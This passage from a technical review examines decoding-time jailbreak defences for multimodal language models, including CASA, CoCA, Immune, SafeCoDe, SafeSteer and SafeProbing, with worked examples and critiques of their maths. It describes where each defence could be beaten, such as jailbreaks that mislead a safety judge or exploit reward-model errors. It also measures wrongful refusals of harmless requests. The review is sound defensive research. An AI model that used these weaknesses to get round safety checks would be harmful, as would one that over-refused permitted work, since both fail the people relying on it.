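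This works because a model that starts with "I" can continue with "I cannot" or "I can help", depending on the request, but can no longer open with a word like "Sure". The method needs no training and adds about 2% to the time per token, but it is a weaker defence than a verdict. On Qwen2.5-7B, three kinds of attack that rewrite or disguise the request succeeded 78% to 96% of the time without a defence and 34% to 38% of the time with this one.

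Forcing the same token on harmless requests can also make models less useful. Gemma-2 refused 21% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 12%. Qwen2.5 solved 63% of a set of programming problems, down from 72%, even though a script removed the sentence that the forced token had started. Gu and colleagues call the losses on such tasks extremely marginal, which understates a drop of nine percentage points, though the same model's score on school mathematics didn't change.

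A longer forced opening does more damage. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, a 2026 paper, reports on Olmo-3-7B, a base model without chat training. Starting its reply with an apology made it refuse both safe and unsafe XSTest requests, including a question about stopping a Python process. Small changes to an opening can also alter its effect. When the forced word was "Okay", the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of the unsafe requests, but to only 0.2% when a blank line preceded the same word. Because a reserved label has none of the unintended associations that ordinary words carry from pretraining, fine-tuning can define what it means. This is a real argument for CASA's approach over trigger words.

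Reserved labels also need protection from users. Jain and colleagues note that users might steer the model if they could write the responding token into a prompt or a reply, and that a public interface should not give them access to it. The same applies to CASA, whose labels are meaningful only if the model alone can produce them.

### Whether the label ends the trade-off

Kumar and colleagues argue that conditioning the response on a label "removes the competition" between safety and usefulness. In ordinary fine-tuning, refusals and helpful answers push the probabilities of the same opening tokens in opposite directions. With a label in place, the two kinds of example no longer conflict, because a response after "unsafe" should always be a refusal and one after "safe" should always be an answer.

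That is right about the second term of the loss, the wording of the response given the label. It says nothing about the first term, the choice of the label. For a harmful request $x$, the chance of a harmful answer has two parts:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(\text{safe} \mid x)\,P(\text{answer} \mid x, \text{safe}) + P(\text{unsafe} \mid x)\,P(\text{answer} \mid x, \text{unsafe})$$

A model can give a harmful answer because it fails to label the request unsafe, or because it labels the request unsafe and answers anyway. Suppose a model labels 40 of 1,000 harmful requests as safe and answers all of them, and also answers 2% of the 960 it labels correctly. It then gives about 59 harmful answers, two thirds of them to requests it mislabelled.

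Jain and colleagues counted how often label and response disagreed in their own model. Of 1,048 replies that began with the refusal token, 29 (2.8%) went on to answer. Many of these were replies to questions about the model's opinions, where it disclaimed having any and then summarised what others think, so few were real failures. The opposite mismatch was more common, as 46 of 323 replies labelled as responses (14%) were refusals. This mismatch is useful for harmful requests, because the model's older safety training can still make it refuse after a wrong "safe" label.

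It also shows that the response depends on more than the label. In CASA's training data, the label always agrees with both the request and the response, so the model could learn to base its response on the request rather than the label. Forcing the wrong label and checking whether the response follows it would test how much the model relies on the label. Jain and colleagues did something similar when they suppressed refusal tokens for one type of request at a time. The model refused fewer requests of that type, with little effect on most other types, which is good evidence that the token controlled the response in their model.

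Making the label stricter involves a trade-off. The model refuses harmless requests mainly because it labels them unsafe, so any change that makes the unsafe label easier to trigger affects harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The table gives the refusal rates that Jain and colleagues measured with a single refusal token, first with normal sampling and then with the token forced whenever its probability passed 0.1.

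| Type of request | Refused, normal sampling | Refused, threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 99.5% | 100% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 90.4% | 94.8% |
| Incomplete or based on a false premise | 90.7% | 95.0% |
| Without a settled answer | 85.8% | 88.5% |
| Treating the model as a person | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| Contrast items, which deserve an answer | 13.3% | 22.8% |

The stricter threshold caught the last half a percent of unsafe requests, but it also raised wrongful refusals from about 50 of the 379 contrast items to about 86. Although nobody retrained the model or changed how it writes answers, choosing a threshold still meant trading safety against usefulness.

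CASA also has an implicit threshold, because greedy decoding picks the more probable of the two labels, which amounts to a cut-off at 50%. An operator could lower the cut-off to miss fewer harmful requests, but the model would then refuse more harmless ones. The trade-off therefore remains, but the label reduces it to a single decision. Jain and colleagues point out that an operator can find a good threshold with little work, because a single pass over each test request gives the label without generating and grading whole answers.

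More labels would ease the trade-off further. In another version, Jain and colleagues gave each of the five reasons for refusing its own token and lowered the threshold for only two of them. Refusal rates for those two types rose from about 85% to 90% and 94%, while wrongful refusals of contrast items rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. CASA has only one pair of labels, so it applies the same standard to requests about weapons and requests for financial advice, although wrongly refusing a request for financial advice does much more harm than wrongly refusing one about weapons, and wrongly answering it does much less.

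How finely an operator could tune CASA depends on its scores. A threshold is most useful when its probabilities are graded and roughly calibrated, so that about 30% of requests scored at 0.3 need a refusal. Jain and colleagues found an average gap between predicted and actual rates of 0.12 for the refusal token itself and 0.27 for whether the reply was a refusal. Dividing the logits by 2 before softmax reduced these gaps only to 0.11 and 0.23. Training creates a different problem for CASA's attention score by driving it toward 0 or 1. Moving the threshold would then change the label only for the few requests with scores in between, and a harmful request that the module scores near 0 would get through at almost any setting.

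## How can word choice be shifted toward refusal without retraining?

CASA's label depends on fine-tuning. CoCA, Immune and SafeCoDe adjust the multimodal model's logits during decoding without changing its weights. All three need access to the logits, so a customer can't add them to a closed model that returns only text.

### CoCA: amplifying a safety prompt

Gao and colleagues found that a short rule in the prompt, such as one forbidding answers about illegal activities, made LLaVA refuse more harmful requests, though still too few. A longer, more detailed rule improved this only slightly, so they kept the rule short and amplified its effect on the logits. The technique is based on contrastive decoding, which originally compared the predictions of a strong language model and a weak one.

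If $z_S$ are the logits for the next token with the safety rule and $z_0$ those without it, CoCA's new logits are

$$z' = z_S + \alpha\,(z_S - z_0)$$

with α set to 4 in the main tests. Because $z_S$ already contains the difference once, the total shift from the undefended logits is five times what the rule achieves by itself. Setting α to 0 gives an ordinary safety prompt.

Suppose the rule lowers the logit of "Sure" by 0.2 and raises that of "Sorry" by 0.4.

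| Token | Logit without rule | Logit with rule | Logit under CoCA | Probability without rule | Probability with rule | Probability under CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 78.7% | 70.8% | 24.5% |
| Sorry | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.7% | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| The | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.7% | 11.7% | 9.0% |

The rule alone multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by about 1.8. CoCA raises that factor to the fifth power, giving about 20.

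Harmless questions should be largely unaffected, but CoCA multiplies every change the rule causes, whether or not it relates to safety. If the rule also makes the model's tone slightly stiffer, CoCA amplifies that stiffness. It can also amplify odd jumps among improbable words. A token with a logit of −4 without the rule and −1 with it would end up with a logit of 11, far ahead of everything in the table. Immune is less prone to this because it picks from a short list of candidates from the base model.

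The wording of the rule matters more under CoCA than in a plain prompt. Gao and colleagues tried a detailed version that listed crimes such as drug trafficking and money laundering. As a plain prompt, it reduced attack success from 52.5% to 41.2% on questions about illegal activity drawn into an image. Under CoCA, attack success was 54.6%, slightly worse than with no defence. The rule also did worse under CoCA than as a plain prompt on hate speech and malware. Gao and colleagues suggest that a complex rule produces a difference that disrupts decoding. Another possibility is that a list of crimes raises the logits of words about those crimes, and CoCA multiplies that increase too.

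In the main tests, each harm scenario had its own rule, so the malware questions came with a rule about malware. An operator can't know in advance which kind of harm a user will ask about, so the results with a single general rule are probably a better guide to performance in deployment. With the general rule, attack success on the malware questions was 45.5%, compared with 27.3% with the tailored one, although the general rule did slightly better on hate speech.

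CoCA can only amplify an effect that the safety rule already has on the model. If a jailbreak suppresses that effect, $z_S$ and $z_0$ are nearly equal, and their difference stays small even when multiplied. Kumar and colleagues saw something like this in Qwen2.5-Omni, where a safety prompt barely reduced failures on text jailbreaks. Within the LLaVA family, CoCA helped the 13-billion-parameter model more than the 7-billion one, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the larger model's better understanding of instructions. They also found that a larger α usually meant fewer harmful answers. But a model that refused everything would score best on such a test, so the result can't show how large α should be.

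### Immune: adding a reward to each candidate

Ghosal and colleagues bring in a reward model, a separate network trained on preference data to give a text a score, with higher scores for better or safer text. Immune repeats four steps for every token:

1. The base model proposes $k$ candidate tokens (10 in the main tests).
2. For each candidate, the system estimates the safety reward that the finished answer would earn if it continued from there.
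3. It divides that estimate by a constant α and adds the log of the probability that the base model gave the candidate.
4. It applies softmax to these totals and draws the next token.

The rule in step 3 follows from a simple optimisation problem. Let $\pi_0(z)$ be the base model's probability for candidate $z$, and $Q(z)$ the expected reward of continuing from it. The defender wants new probabilities $\pi$ that earn a high reward without departing too far from the base model:

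$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_z \pi(z)\,Q(z) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_z \pi(z)\log\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. Now define a candidate solution

$$\pi^*(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(z)\,e^{Q(z)/\alpha}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives $Q(z) = \alpha\,[\log \pi^*(z) - \log \pi_0(z) + \log Z]$. Substituting this into the objective cancels every $\log\pi_0$ term and leaves

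$$\alpha \log Z \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the second part depends on $\pi$. It is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best choice. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of $\pi^*$ is $\log\pi_0(z) + Q(z)/\alpha$, the total in step 3.

The constant α sets how heavily departures from the base model are penalised. In the next table, the expected rewards are −1 for "Sure", 2 for "Sorry" and 0 for "The".

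| Token | Base probability | α = 5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 70% | 62.1% | 21.5% | 1.6% |
| Sorry | 10% | 16.2% | 61.8% | 94.9% |
| The | 20% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.5% |

A large α leaves the base model's preferences almost unchanged, and lowering it gives the reward more influence until it decides nearly every token. In CoCA, by contrast, a larger α strengthens the defence. A token that is 100 times less probable than its rival needs a reward advantage of $\alpha\ln 100$, about 4.6α, to become equally likely. Ghosal and colleagues found that α = 1 and $k$ = 10 gave the best balance of safety and usefulness on LLaVA-1.5. Their α is little guide to other setups, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α.

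The algorithm's notation does not specify whether the 10 candidates are the most probable tokens or random draws from the base model. The difference matters when refusals are rare. A refusal word with a probability of 1% may well be among the 10 most probable tokens, but it would appear in a set of 10 random draws only about 10% of the time.

#### What the reward model can see

$Q$ is defined as an average over all the ways the base model might finish the answer. Nobody can compute that exactly, and generating even one full continuation for each of 10 candidates at every token would be extremely slow. Immune made LLaVA-1.5's answers only about 40% slower, so the implementation almost certainly uses a faster estimate. The obvious option is to score the unfinished text directly, but then the reward model may have to score an answer only one word long.

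The reward model in the main tests builds on Llama 3.1 8B, which handles only text, so it scores the written question and the growing answer without the picture. When the harmful words are in the picture, the reward model has little evidence of harm until the answer starts to spell it out. When the danger lies in the scene, as in MSSBench's cliff example, the answer may never look harmful without the picture. The reward model's training data also covers more than safety. One of its four preference datasets, WildGuard, is mainly about safety, while HelpSteer2 and Magpie cover general quality. This mix may help Immune keep its answers useful, but it means that a high reward reflects general quality as well as safety.

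CoCA turns out to follow the same rule with a homemade reward. In terms of probabilities, its formula is

$$p'(z) \;\propto\; p_S(z)\left(\frac{p_S(z)}{p_0(z)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

CoCA's rule is $\pi^*$ with the prompted model as the base, $\log(p_S/p_0)$ as the reward, and an Immune-style α of 1/4. In practice, the two methods therefore differ in where the reward comes from. CoCA's reward needs no extra model, but its quality is limited by how the model responds to the sentence added to its prompt. Immune's reward can draw on knowledge about harm that the base model lacks.

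One experiment by Ghosal and colleagues partly separates the effect of the decoding rule from that of the reward model. They took a version of Qwen-VL that other researchers had fine-tuned on preference data, including ratings for ethics, and used the difference between it and the original as the reward. On text jailbreaks, attack success was 23% for the original model and 18% for the fine-tuned one. Using the fine-tuned model only as a reward lowered it to 15% or 12%, depending on how they estimated $Q$, and using the external reward model lowered it to 9%. So the same preference data reduced attack success more through the decoding rule than through fine-tuning, and a better reward reduced it further. Ghosal and colleagues name one grader for the 23% and 9% figures in one table and a different grader in another, so the exact gaps are a little uncertain.

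### Does it help to move after the attacker?

Ghosal and colleagues give a general argument for defending during decoding. Safety training happens before the attack, so an attacker can search for a prompt that it didn't cover. Immune runs after the attacker has chosen a prompt, so it can adapt the response to that prompt.

Moving second is indeed an advantage in a game like this. Suppose there are two attacks and two guards, and each guard stops only one of the attacks. A defender who commits to a guard first loses, because the attacker picks the other attack. A defender who sees the attack first always wins. In general, for any payoff $f$ that the defender wants to raise,

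$$\max_{\pi}\min_{p} f(p,\pi) \;\le\; \min_{p}\max_{\pi} f(p,\pi)$$

The outer operator usually represents the player who moves first. On that reading, the defender on the left side (max–min) commits to a policy $\pi$ before the attacker picks the prompts $p$, while the defender on the right side (min–max) chooses $\pi$ in response to them. Ghosal and colleagues assign the expressions the other way round, writing training as min–max and Immune as max–min, which would give Immune the weaker position. Their verbal argument doesn't depend on this slip, but the formula doesn't support that argument.

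An attacker who knows about the defence is a harder problem. The operator chooses the reward model, $k$ and α before any prompt arrives, and Immune is a fixed procedure from then on. An attacker who knows the procedure, or can query it often enough, can look for prompts that defeat the whole procedure, not just the base model. Against this attacker, the defender has moved first after all. An ordinary safety-trained model also computes its answer after it receives the prompt, so timing alone doesn't set Immune apart. The paper's formal analysis doesn't cover an attacker who knows about the defence, because it assumes the attacker chooses prompts by how the undefended model answers them.

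Knowing the defence wouldn't help an attacker if the reward model scored every answer correctly, a safe token were always among the candidates, and the reward always outweighed the base model's preference, because every prompt would then lead to a safe answer. The question is then how good the scoring is, and it no longer matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. There is some reason to expect scoring answers to be easier than recognising disguised requests. A disguise can hide what a request is about, but the answer usually has to state the harmful content plainly to be of any use, so a checker that reads the answer faces less variety than one that has to foresee every disguise.

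How well Immune would work in practice is unknown. Ghosal and colleagues tested it only on fixed sets of prompts, and they acknowledge that they did not evaluate attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. They also concede that the reward model can itself be attacked.

### What the safety bound assumes

The paper also proves an upper limit on how much safety an attacker can take away. It compares two averages of the safety reward $R$: what the best possible answers would earn on ordinary prompts, and what Immune's answers earn on the attacker's prompts. The theorem says

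$$\text{gap} \;\le\; R_{max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_{adv})} \;+\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_*\,\|\,\rho_0)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_{adv}$ are the distributions of ordinary and adversarial prompts, $\rho_*$ is the distribution of answers that is best for the reward, and $\rho_0$ is the base model's distribution of answers. The first term grows as the attacker's prompts become less like ordinary ones. The second grows as the base model's answers depart from the safest ones, and shrinks as α decreases.

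The theorem defines safety by the reward model's score, $R$. Both averages are averages of $R$, so a harmful answer that $R$ scores highly counts as safe. The bound doesn't account for errors in the reward model, which an informed attacker would exploit. It also assumes that rewards never exceed $R_{max}$. The proof needs a lower bound on rewards as well, such as zero, because otherwise a few catastrophically bad answers could make the gap arbitrarily large.

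The proof also assumes that Immune's decoding is exactly optimal for whole answers, but the derivation above shows only that it is optimal one token at a time. For whole answers, the ideal weight on a token is the average of $e^{R/\alpha}$ over the possible continuations, while Immune uses $e$ raised to the average of $R/\alpha$. Suppose α is 1 and a token is equally likely to lead to an answer with $R = 0$ or one with $R = 4$. Immune's weight is then $e^2$, while the ideal weight is about $e^{3.3}$. Restricting the choice to 10 candidates and estimating $Q$ move the method further from the optimum that the proof assumes.

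Even if these assumptions hold, the bound may be too loose to be useful against jailbreaks. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the second term is close to zero because safety training has already brought the base model near $\rho_*$. That is plausible for ordinary prompts, but a successful jailbreak is a prompt on which the base model rarely gives the safe answer. If the base model gives the best-scoring answers a combined probability of 0.1%, the KL term is at least $\ln 1000$, about 6.9. With α = 1, the theorem then allows a gap of 6.9 units of reward, which guarantees nothing if the reward runs from 0 to 1. The theorem is best read as showing which quantities matter, and the case for Immune rests on its experiments.

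### SafeCoDe: the picture and a verdict

Liu and colleagues designed SafeCoDe for requests whose risk depends on the scene in the image. They released it in September 2025 and revised it in August 2026. They found that models decide whether to refuse based mostly on the written text, and SafeCoDe aims to correct both refusals of safe requests and answers to unsafe ones.

The method first makes a blurred reference by adding random noise to every pixel of the image, enough to hide the objects but not the rough colours and textures. It runs the model on the real image and on the noised copy, and subtracts a fraction of the second set of logits from the first:

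$$z^{cd} = z_{real} - \alpha\, z_{noised}$$

with α = 0.3 by default. Tokens that the real picture makes more likely gain ground on tokens that the model would have produced without seeing much.

A second model then judges the request from the image, the user's question and a caption of the image, which Liu and colleagues obtain from a stronger model such as GPT-4o. It returns one word, "safe" or "unsafe". SafeCoDe adds a constant $\lambda_{boost}$ to the logits of refusal tokens if the verdict is unsafe, and subtracts a constant $\lambda_{supp}$ from them if it is safe. The refusal tokens come from a fixed list of English phrases like "I'm sorry" and "I cannot".

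In the following example, the written question is harmless, both constants are 1.5, and the real picture makes "Sorry" somewhat more likely than the noised one does.

| Token | Real image | Noised image | After subtraction | If unsafe | If safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Sorry | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 2.85 | −0.15 |
| The | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
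| Probability of "Sorry" | 16.4% | 4.4% | 29.9% | 65.7% | 8.7% |

Unlike a defence that can only add caution, SafeCoDe can also make refusal less likely. In the last row, a safe verdict makes refusal about half as likely as in the undefended model. This is how the method tries to reduce over-refusal, but a mistaken safe verdict removes refusals that the model would have produced by itself.

The subtraction has a side effect that CoCA's formula avoids. If the picture makes no difference, the two sets of logits are equal and $z^{cd}$ is 0.7 times the original. This shrinks all gaps between tokens by 30%, so a fixed boost can reverse larger gaps. If "Sure" leads "Sorry" by 2, boosting "Sorry" by 1.5 would not normally put it ahead, but it does after subtraction cuts the lead to 1.4. In CoCA, equal logits cancel and nothing changes. The shrinkage may partly explain why a larger α made SafeCoDe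 worse in tests on LLaVA-1.6, where it refused more harmless requests and was less accurate on the scene-dependent ones.

Liu and colleagues give two examples of the contrast. For a picture of a properly stored pill bottle, the probability of "sorry" as the third token was 14% with the noised image and 5% with the real one. For a picture of someone mixing dangerous chemicals, it was 11% with the noised image and 22% with the real one. Both differences are in the intended direction, but two selected cases can't show how often this happens. The amount of noise had a moderate effect. On Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on MSSBench was 62.2% at the default level, 59.8% with a quarter of the noise and 58.7% with four times as much. Too little noise leaves the copy too similar to the original, and too much removes the colours and textures that the two should share.

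SafeCoDe adjusts only about the first five tokens. In tests on LLaVA-1.6, Liu and colleagues found that adjusting five tokens instead of two improved results on both dangerous and harmless requests. Adjusting more than five added little safety and made the model refuse more harmless requests. This fits earlier evidence that the opening words largely decide whether a model answers.

Liu and colleagues use the same list of refusal phrases to steer the model and to count its refusals. A model that SafeCoDe steers away from "I'm sorry" might decline in other words, and that refusal would not be counted. Some of the measured drop in over-refusal could therefore reflect a change in wording rather than fewer refusals. This probably does not explain most of the drop for Qwen3-VL-32B, because the contrast alone, without suppressing refusal words, reduced refusals of harmless requests nearly as much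 as the full method did. The fixed list is also specific to English and to the phrasing of the models tested. Liu and colleagues suggest instead collecting each model's usual refusal openings from a small sample, much as D-STT does to find its trigger token.

### Replacing GPT-4o as the judge

The defence calls GPT-4o for every request, so its results might be due to GPT-4o. To test this, Liu and colleagues changed the judge but kept Qwen3-VL-32B as the model that answers. The table gives each judge's own accuracy on MSSBench, then the defended model's accuracy and how often it refused MOSSBench's harmless requests.

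| Judge | Judge's accuracy | MSSBench accuracy | MOSSBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended model) | – | 53.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.2% | 55.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned | 64.4% | 60.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 65.0% | 6.3% |

Replacing GPT-4o with the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, so that the model judged its own input, lowered the MSSBench score by two percentage points and raised over-refusal by 1.3 points. Qwen3-VL-32B responded appropriately in 53% of cases when it answered directly, barely above chance, but was right in 68% when it had to give a verdict. GPT-4o shows a similar gap, with 53% when answering and 73% when judging. Some of the improvement may come from the caption that the judge receives, but the results are still good evidence that asking for an explicit judgment brings out information the model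 doesn't use when it answers directly. CASA's label rests on the same premise.

Adding the 3-billion-parameter judge made the defence worse than the contrast step alone, though still better than no defence, as Liu and colleagues stress. The contrast step alone reached 56.9% on MSSBench and 6.7% refusals on MOSSBench. With the judge, the defence did slightly worse on MSSBench and much worse on MOSSBench. (A second table in the paper lists the full method's scores for the contrast-only version of this model, apparently by mistake.) The judge's verdicts are right only 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so they push the model wrongly toward or away from refusal in the other 42% of cases.

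Fine-tuning the small judge on general safety labels derived from MM-SafetyBench, with no examples from the two test sets, recovered much of the loss. It then scored higher on MSSBench than the contrast alone, but still refused more harmless requests. An operator without a large judge would need to check this before turning on the verdict.

The paper also compares SafeCoDe with Immune, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the paper describes Immune in two different ways. The main text incorrectly describes it as retrieving safety examples from a memory, while the appendix describes reward-guided decoding in which GPT-4o scores the partial answers. Ghosal and colleagues' original version of Immune used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, so the comparison may be weak evidence of how well that version works.

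Even GPT-4o's verdict was wrong for more than a quarter of the MSSBench requests. That error rate combines missed dangers with false alarms. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary refusal, but after a missed danger, SafeCoDe makes refusal tokens less likely during the opening words and has no later check to correct the mistake. A jailbreak that misleads the judge could therefore leave the defended model more likely to answer than the undefended one.

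## How can hidden states be checked while the answer is written?

SafeCoDe gets its safety verdict before the answer starts and stops adjusting the decoding after about five tokens. Other defences check the multimodal model's internal states for evidence of harm, in some cases throughout the answer. Because that model has processed the picture, these states can contain evidence that Immune's text-only reward model never receives.

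### SafeSteer's probe

Zeng and colleagues fit SafeSteer's probe to the final-layer hidden state $h_0$ at the end of the prompt. They subtract the average state $m$, keep only the first four principal components $C$, and apply logistic regression to the result:

$$v = C^\top (h_0 - m), \qquad s = W^\top v + b$$

The regression learns only five values, the four weights in $W$ and the bias $b$, so it can memorise little about the training requests. But principal component analysis ignores the labels, and the requests vary in topic and picture style as well as in harmfulness, so these four directions may not be the best ones for detecting harm.

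While the model writes, SafeSteer repeats three steps for each token:

1. The model's logits supply a shortlist of $k$ candidate tokens.
2. The model processes each candidate as if it had been chosen, which gives a hidden state for each.
3. The probe scores those states, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the system draws the next token.

SafeSteer therefore uses the logits only to make the shortlist. Immune adds its reward to the log of the base model's probability, while SafeSteer leaves out that probability and starts with all $k$ candidates equally likely. If five candidates had the same probe score, each would have a 20% chance of being chosen, even if the model had given one of them 96%. A small $k$ limits how much this can harm ordinary answers. Zeng and colleagues tried values from 5 to 20 and found that small ones worked best, which they attribute to safe tokens already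 ranking high in the Qwen models.

Zeng and colleagues write that SafeSteer favours safer tokens, and the softmax correctly does this by favouring high values of $s$. Their name for $s$, "harmful score", is misleading because it suggests that low values are safer. The probe learned to give high scores to states that follow harmful requests. After such a request, states that lead to a refusal score higher than those that lead to a harmful answer. A high score therefore means something like "the model is detecting harm", which goes with refusal. In this example, a harmful request has produced a shortlist of three.

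| Candidate | Model's own probability | Probe score | Chance if high scores win | Chance if low scores win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 90% | 0.5 | 6.7% | 59.2% |
| Here | 8% | 1.0 | 11.1% | 35.9% |
| Sorry | 1% | 3.0 | 82.1% | 4.9% |

Someone who took the name literally and reversed the sign would have a system that steers away from refusals.

Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the result. To the extent that a harmful request raises all the scores equally, the re-ranking hardly depends on how harmful the request is. If "Sorry" also outscores "Sure" after a harmless question, SafeSteer will favour "Sorry" there too, provided that word is on the shortlist. The paper describes no condition that turns re-ranking off for harmless inputs, so their main protection would then be that refusal words seldom make the shortlist.

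This makes it puzzling that the defended models refused fewer of VLGuard's harmless requests. One possible reason is that Zeng and colleagues count refusals by matching phrases such as "I'm sorry". A system that ignores the model's ranking within the shortlist could break up those phrases without making the answer more helpful.

### When no refusal is on the shortlist

If "Sorry" ranks 30th and $k$ is 10, SafeSteer cannot choose it, whatever the probe scores are. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that in such cases SafeSteer favours the best available candidate at each step, so the text gradually becomes less harmful.

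For image attacks, they try to get refusal words onto the shortlist by shifting the hidden state after prompt processing. They average the states of harmful requests with generated pictures, and separately those of plain-text harmful requests with blank images. From the two averages they compute

$$\mu = \mu_{image} - \mu_{text}, \qquad \alpha = \lVert h_0 - \mu_{text} \rVert, \qquad h_0' = h_0 + \alpha\mu$$

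and apply the shift only when SafeSteer has classified the input as harmful. The idea is to move a request with a harmful picture to where plain-text harmful requests lie, because the model refuses those more reliably.

As printed, the equations do the opposite. The vector $\mu$ points from the text average to the image average, so adding it moves the state further from the text requests, while subtracting it would move the state closer. The size of the shift is also a problem, because $\alpha$ is already a distance and the formula multiplies it by $\mu$, which has a length of its own. If a request's state equals $\mu_{image}$ and $\mu$ has length 5, the printed formula moves the state from 5 to 30 units away from the text average. Subtracting instead overshoots and leaves the state 20 units away on the other side. The state lands on the text average only if $\mu$ is both subtracted and divided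 by its length. The code behind the experiments may well handle both points, but anyone rebuilding SafeSteer from the paper would have to resolve them first.

An ablation gives some evidence on whether the two parts work as intended. The table shows attack success on MM-SafetyBench's generated pictures.

| Model | No defence | Vector only | Probe only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.7% | 38.3% | 36.6% | 36.2% |
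| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.0% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 5.7% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 1.0% |

Qwen3-VL shows the pattern that the design predicts: the vector brings refusals onto the shortlist, the probe picks them, and neither achieves much alone. On Qwen2.5-VL, either part was nearly enough. LLaVA-1.5 barely improved, which fits a limitation that Zeng and colleagues mention themselves. The vector can only pass on whatever safety the model has for text, and undefended LLaVA-1.5 already answered 21% of the plain-text harmful questions. (For Qwen2.5-VL, two of the paper's matching figures for drawn text look unreliable. The vector-only and probe-only versions have exactly the same figure as the undefended model, and it doesn't fit the averages printed for those two versions.)

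The classifier that decides when to apply the vector can also fail. Requests with harmful pictures lie nearer the harmless cluster, so the classifier is most likely to miss the requests that the vector is meant for.

### Reading the first token's logits

An earlier and simpler method makes one decision before the answer begins. *The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a linear classifier on the logits for the first output token, of which LLaVA has 32,000. If the classifier detects an attack, the system writes a fixed opening that apologises, warns that an answer would be harmful and ends with "because". The model then supplies the reason.

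The method needs only logits, but it uses much the same information as SafeSteer's probe does at the end of the prompt. Logits are a linear function of the normalised final hidden state, so any linear classifier on the logits is also a linear classifier on that state.

Zhao and colleagues chose their harmless examples more carefully than most later researchers did. Because attacks are too easy to tell from ordinary benchmark questions, they had GPT-4 write 1,800 harmless questions and turned them into pictures in MM-SafetyBench's style. The classifier was right 87% to 92% of the time for LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl. Its accuracy changed little when they reworded the prompt, for instance by asking the model directly whether an answer would be harmful.

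A classifier using the outputs of CLIP, a separate image-and-text encoder that doesn't write answers, also detected the attacks well. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of bias in the datasets. CLIP may well represent some harmful content, so its success doesn't prove that the classifiers relied on superficial differences. But because of that success, high accuracy on these datasets is weak evidence that the language model understands harm.

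Fine-tuning LLaVA on the classifier's training data made it better at judging requests, but still worse than the classifier. A new classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's logits was usually less accurate than the original. An operator who uses both methods should therefore retrain and retest the classifier after fine-tuning.

*SALLIE* (2026) describes a more recent detector that still decides before the model writes anything, using hidden activations from a single pass over the input. The paper fits each probe to text and image inputs together but allows a different threshold for each.

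### A reminder in the middle of the answer

Tang and colleagues designed the Safety Reminder for answers that have already started to go wrong. It is a soft prompt made of four learned vectors, which take the place of words in the model's input but don't correspond to actual words. Training changes only these vectors and a small detector, not the model's own weights.

For each harmful training request, Tang and colleagues supply the beginning of a harmful answer, insert the reminder and train the reminder to produce a refusal from that point. For harmless requests, they insert it at a random place in a good answer and train it to let the answer continue. They train the detector, a logistic regression on the final-layer hidden state, at the same time, so that the four vectors are also trained to separate harmful from harmless cases. On LLaVA-1.5, this joint training reduced attack success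 from 9.1% to 1.4% on FigStep and from 14.0% to 3.9% on MM-SafetyBench.

During generation, the detector runs after every 16 tokens, and the system inserts the reminder only if the estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.9. It is unclear which hidden state the detector reads at these checks. In training, it reads the one at the last of the reminder's vectors, but here it must run before the reminder is inserted. The system may have to process the reminder provisionally at each check and discard it if the estimate is too low.

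Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. An answer of 256 tokens is checked 16 times, and a single hit is enough to flag it. In a test with 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, the detector for LLaVA-1.5 caught 98.5% of the harmful ones. Its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 55 of the harmless ones, or 14%. If false alarms were independent across the 16 checks, a rate of 0.9% per check would produce that many. Tang and colleagues found that checking more often lowered attack success but also made the model less useful.

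A false alarm does less damage here than in a method that stops the answer, because the reminder is trained to let harmless answers continue. The defended LLaVA-1.5 refused under 2% of MM-Vet's harmless questions, compared with the detector's false-alarm rate of 14%, although the two tests used different prompts.

### Testing for a disclaimer

SafeProbing, introduced in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, does not read hidden states directly. At a random 20% of tokens, it adds the words "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished answer and measures how strongly the model expects "illegal and unethical" to follow. If $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the tokens of that ending, $x$ is the request and $y_{\le t}$ the answer so far, the measure is

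$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid x,\, y_{\le t},\, \text{"Note that this is"},\, d_{<i})$$

A low $L$ means that the model assigns high probability to the disclaimer's tokens. If $L$ drops below 2 at any check, the system stops and returns a fixed refusal. This threshold corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%.

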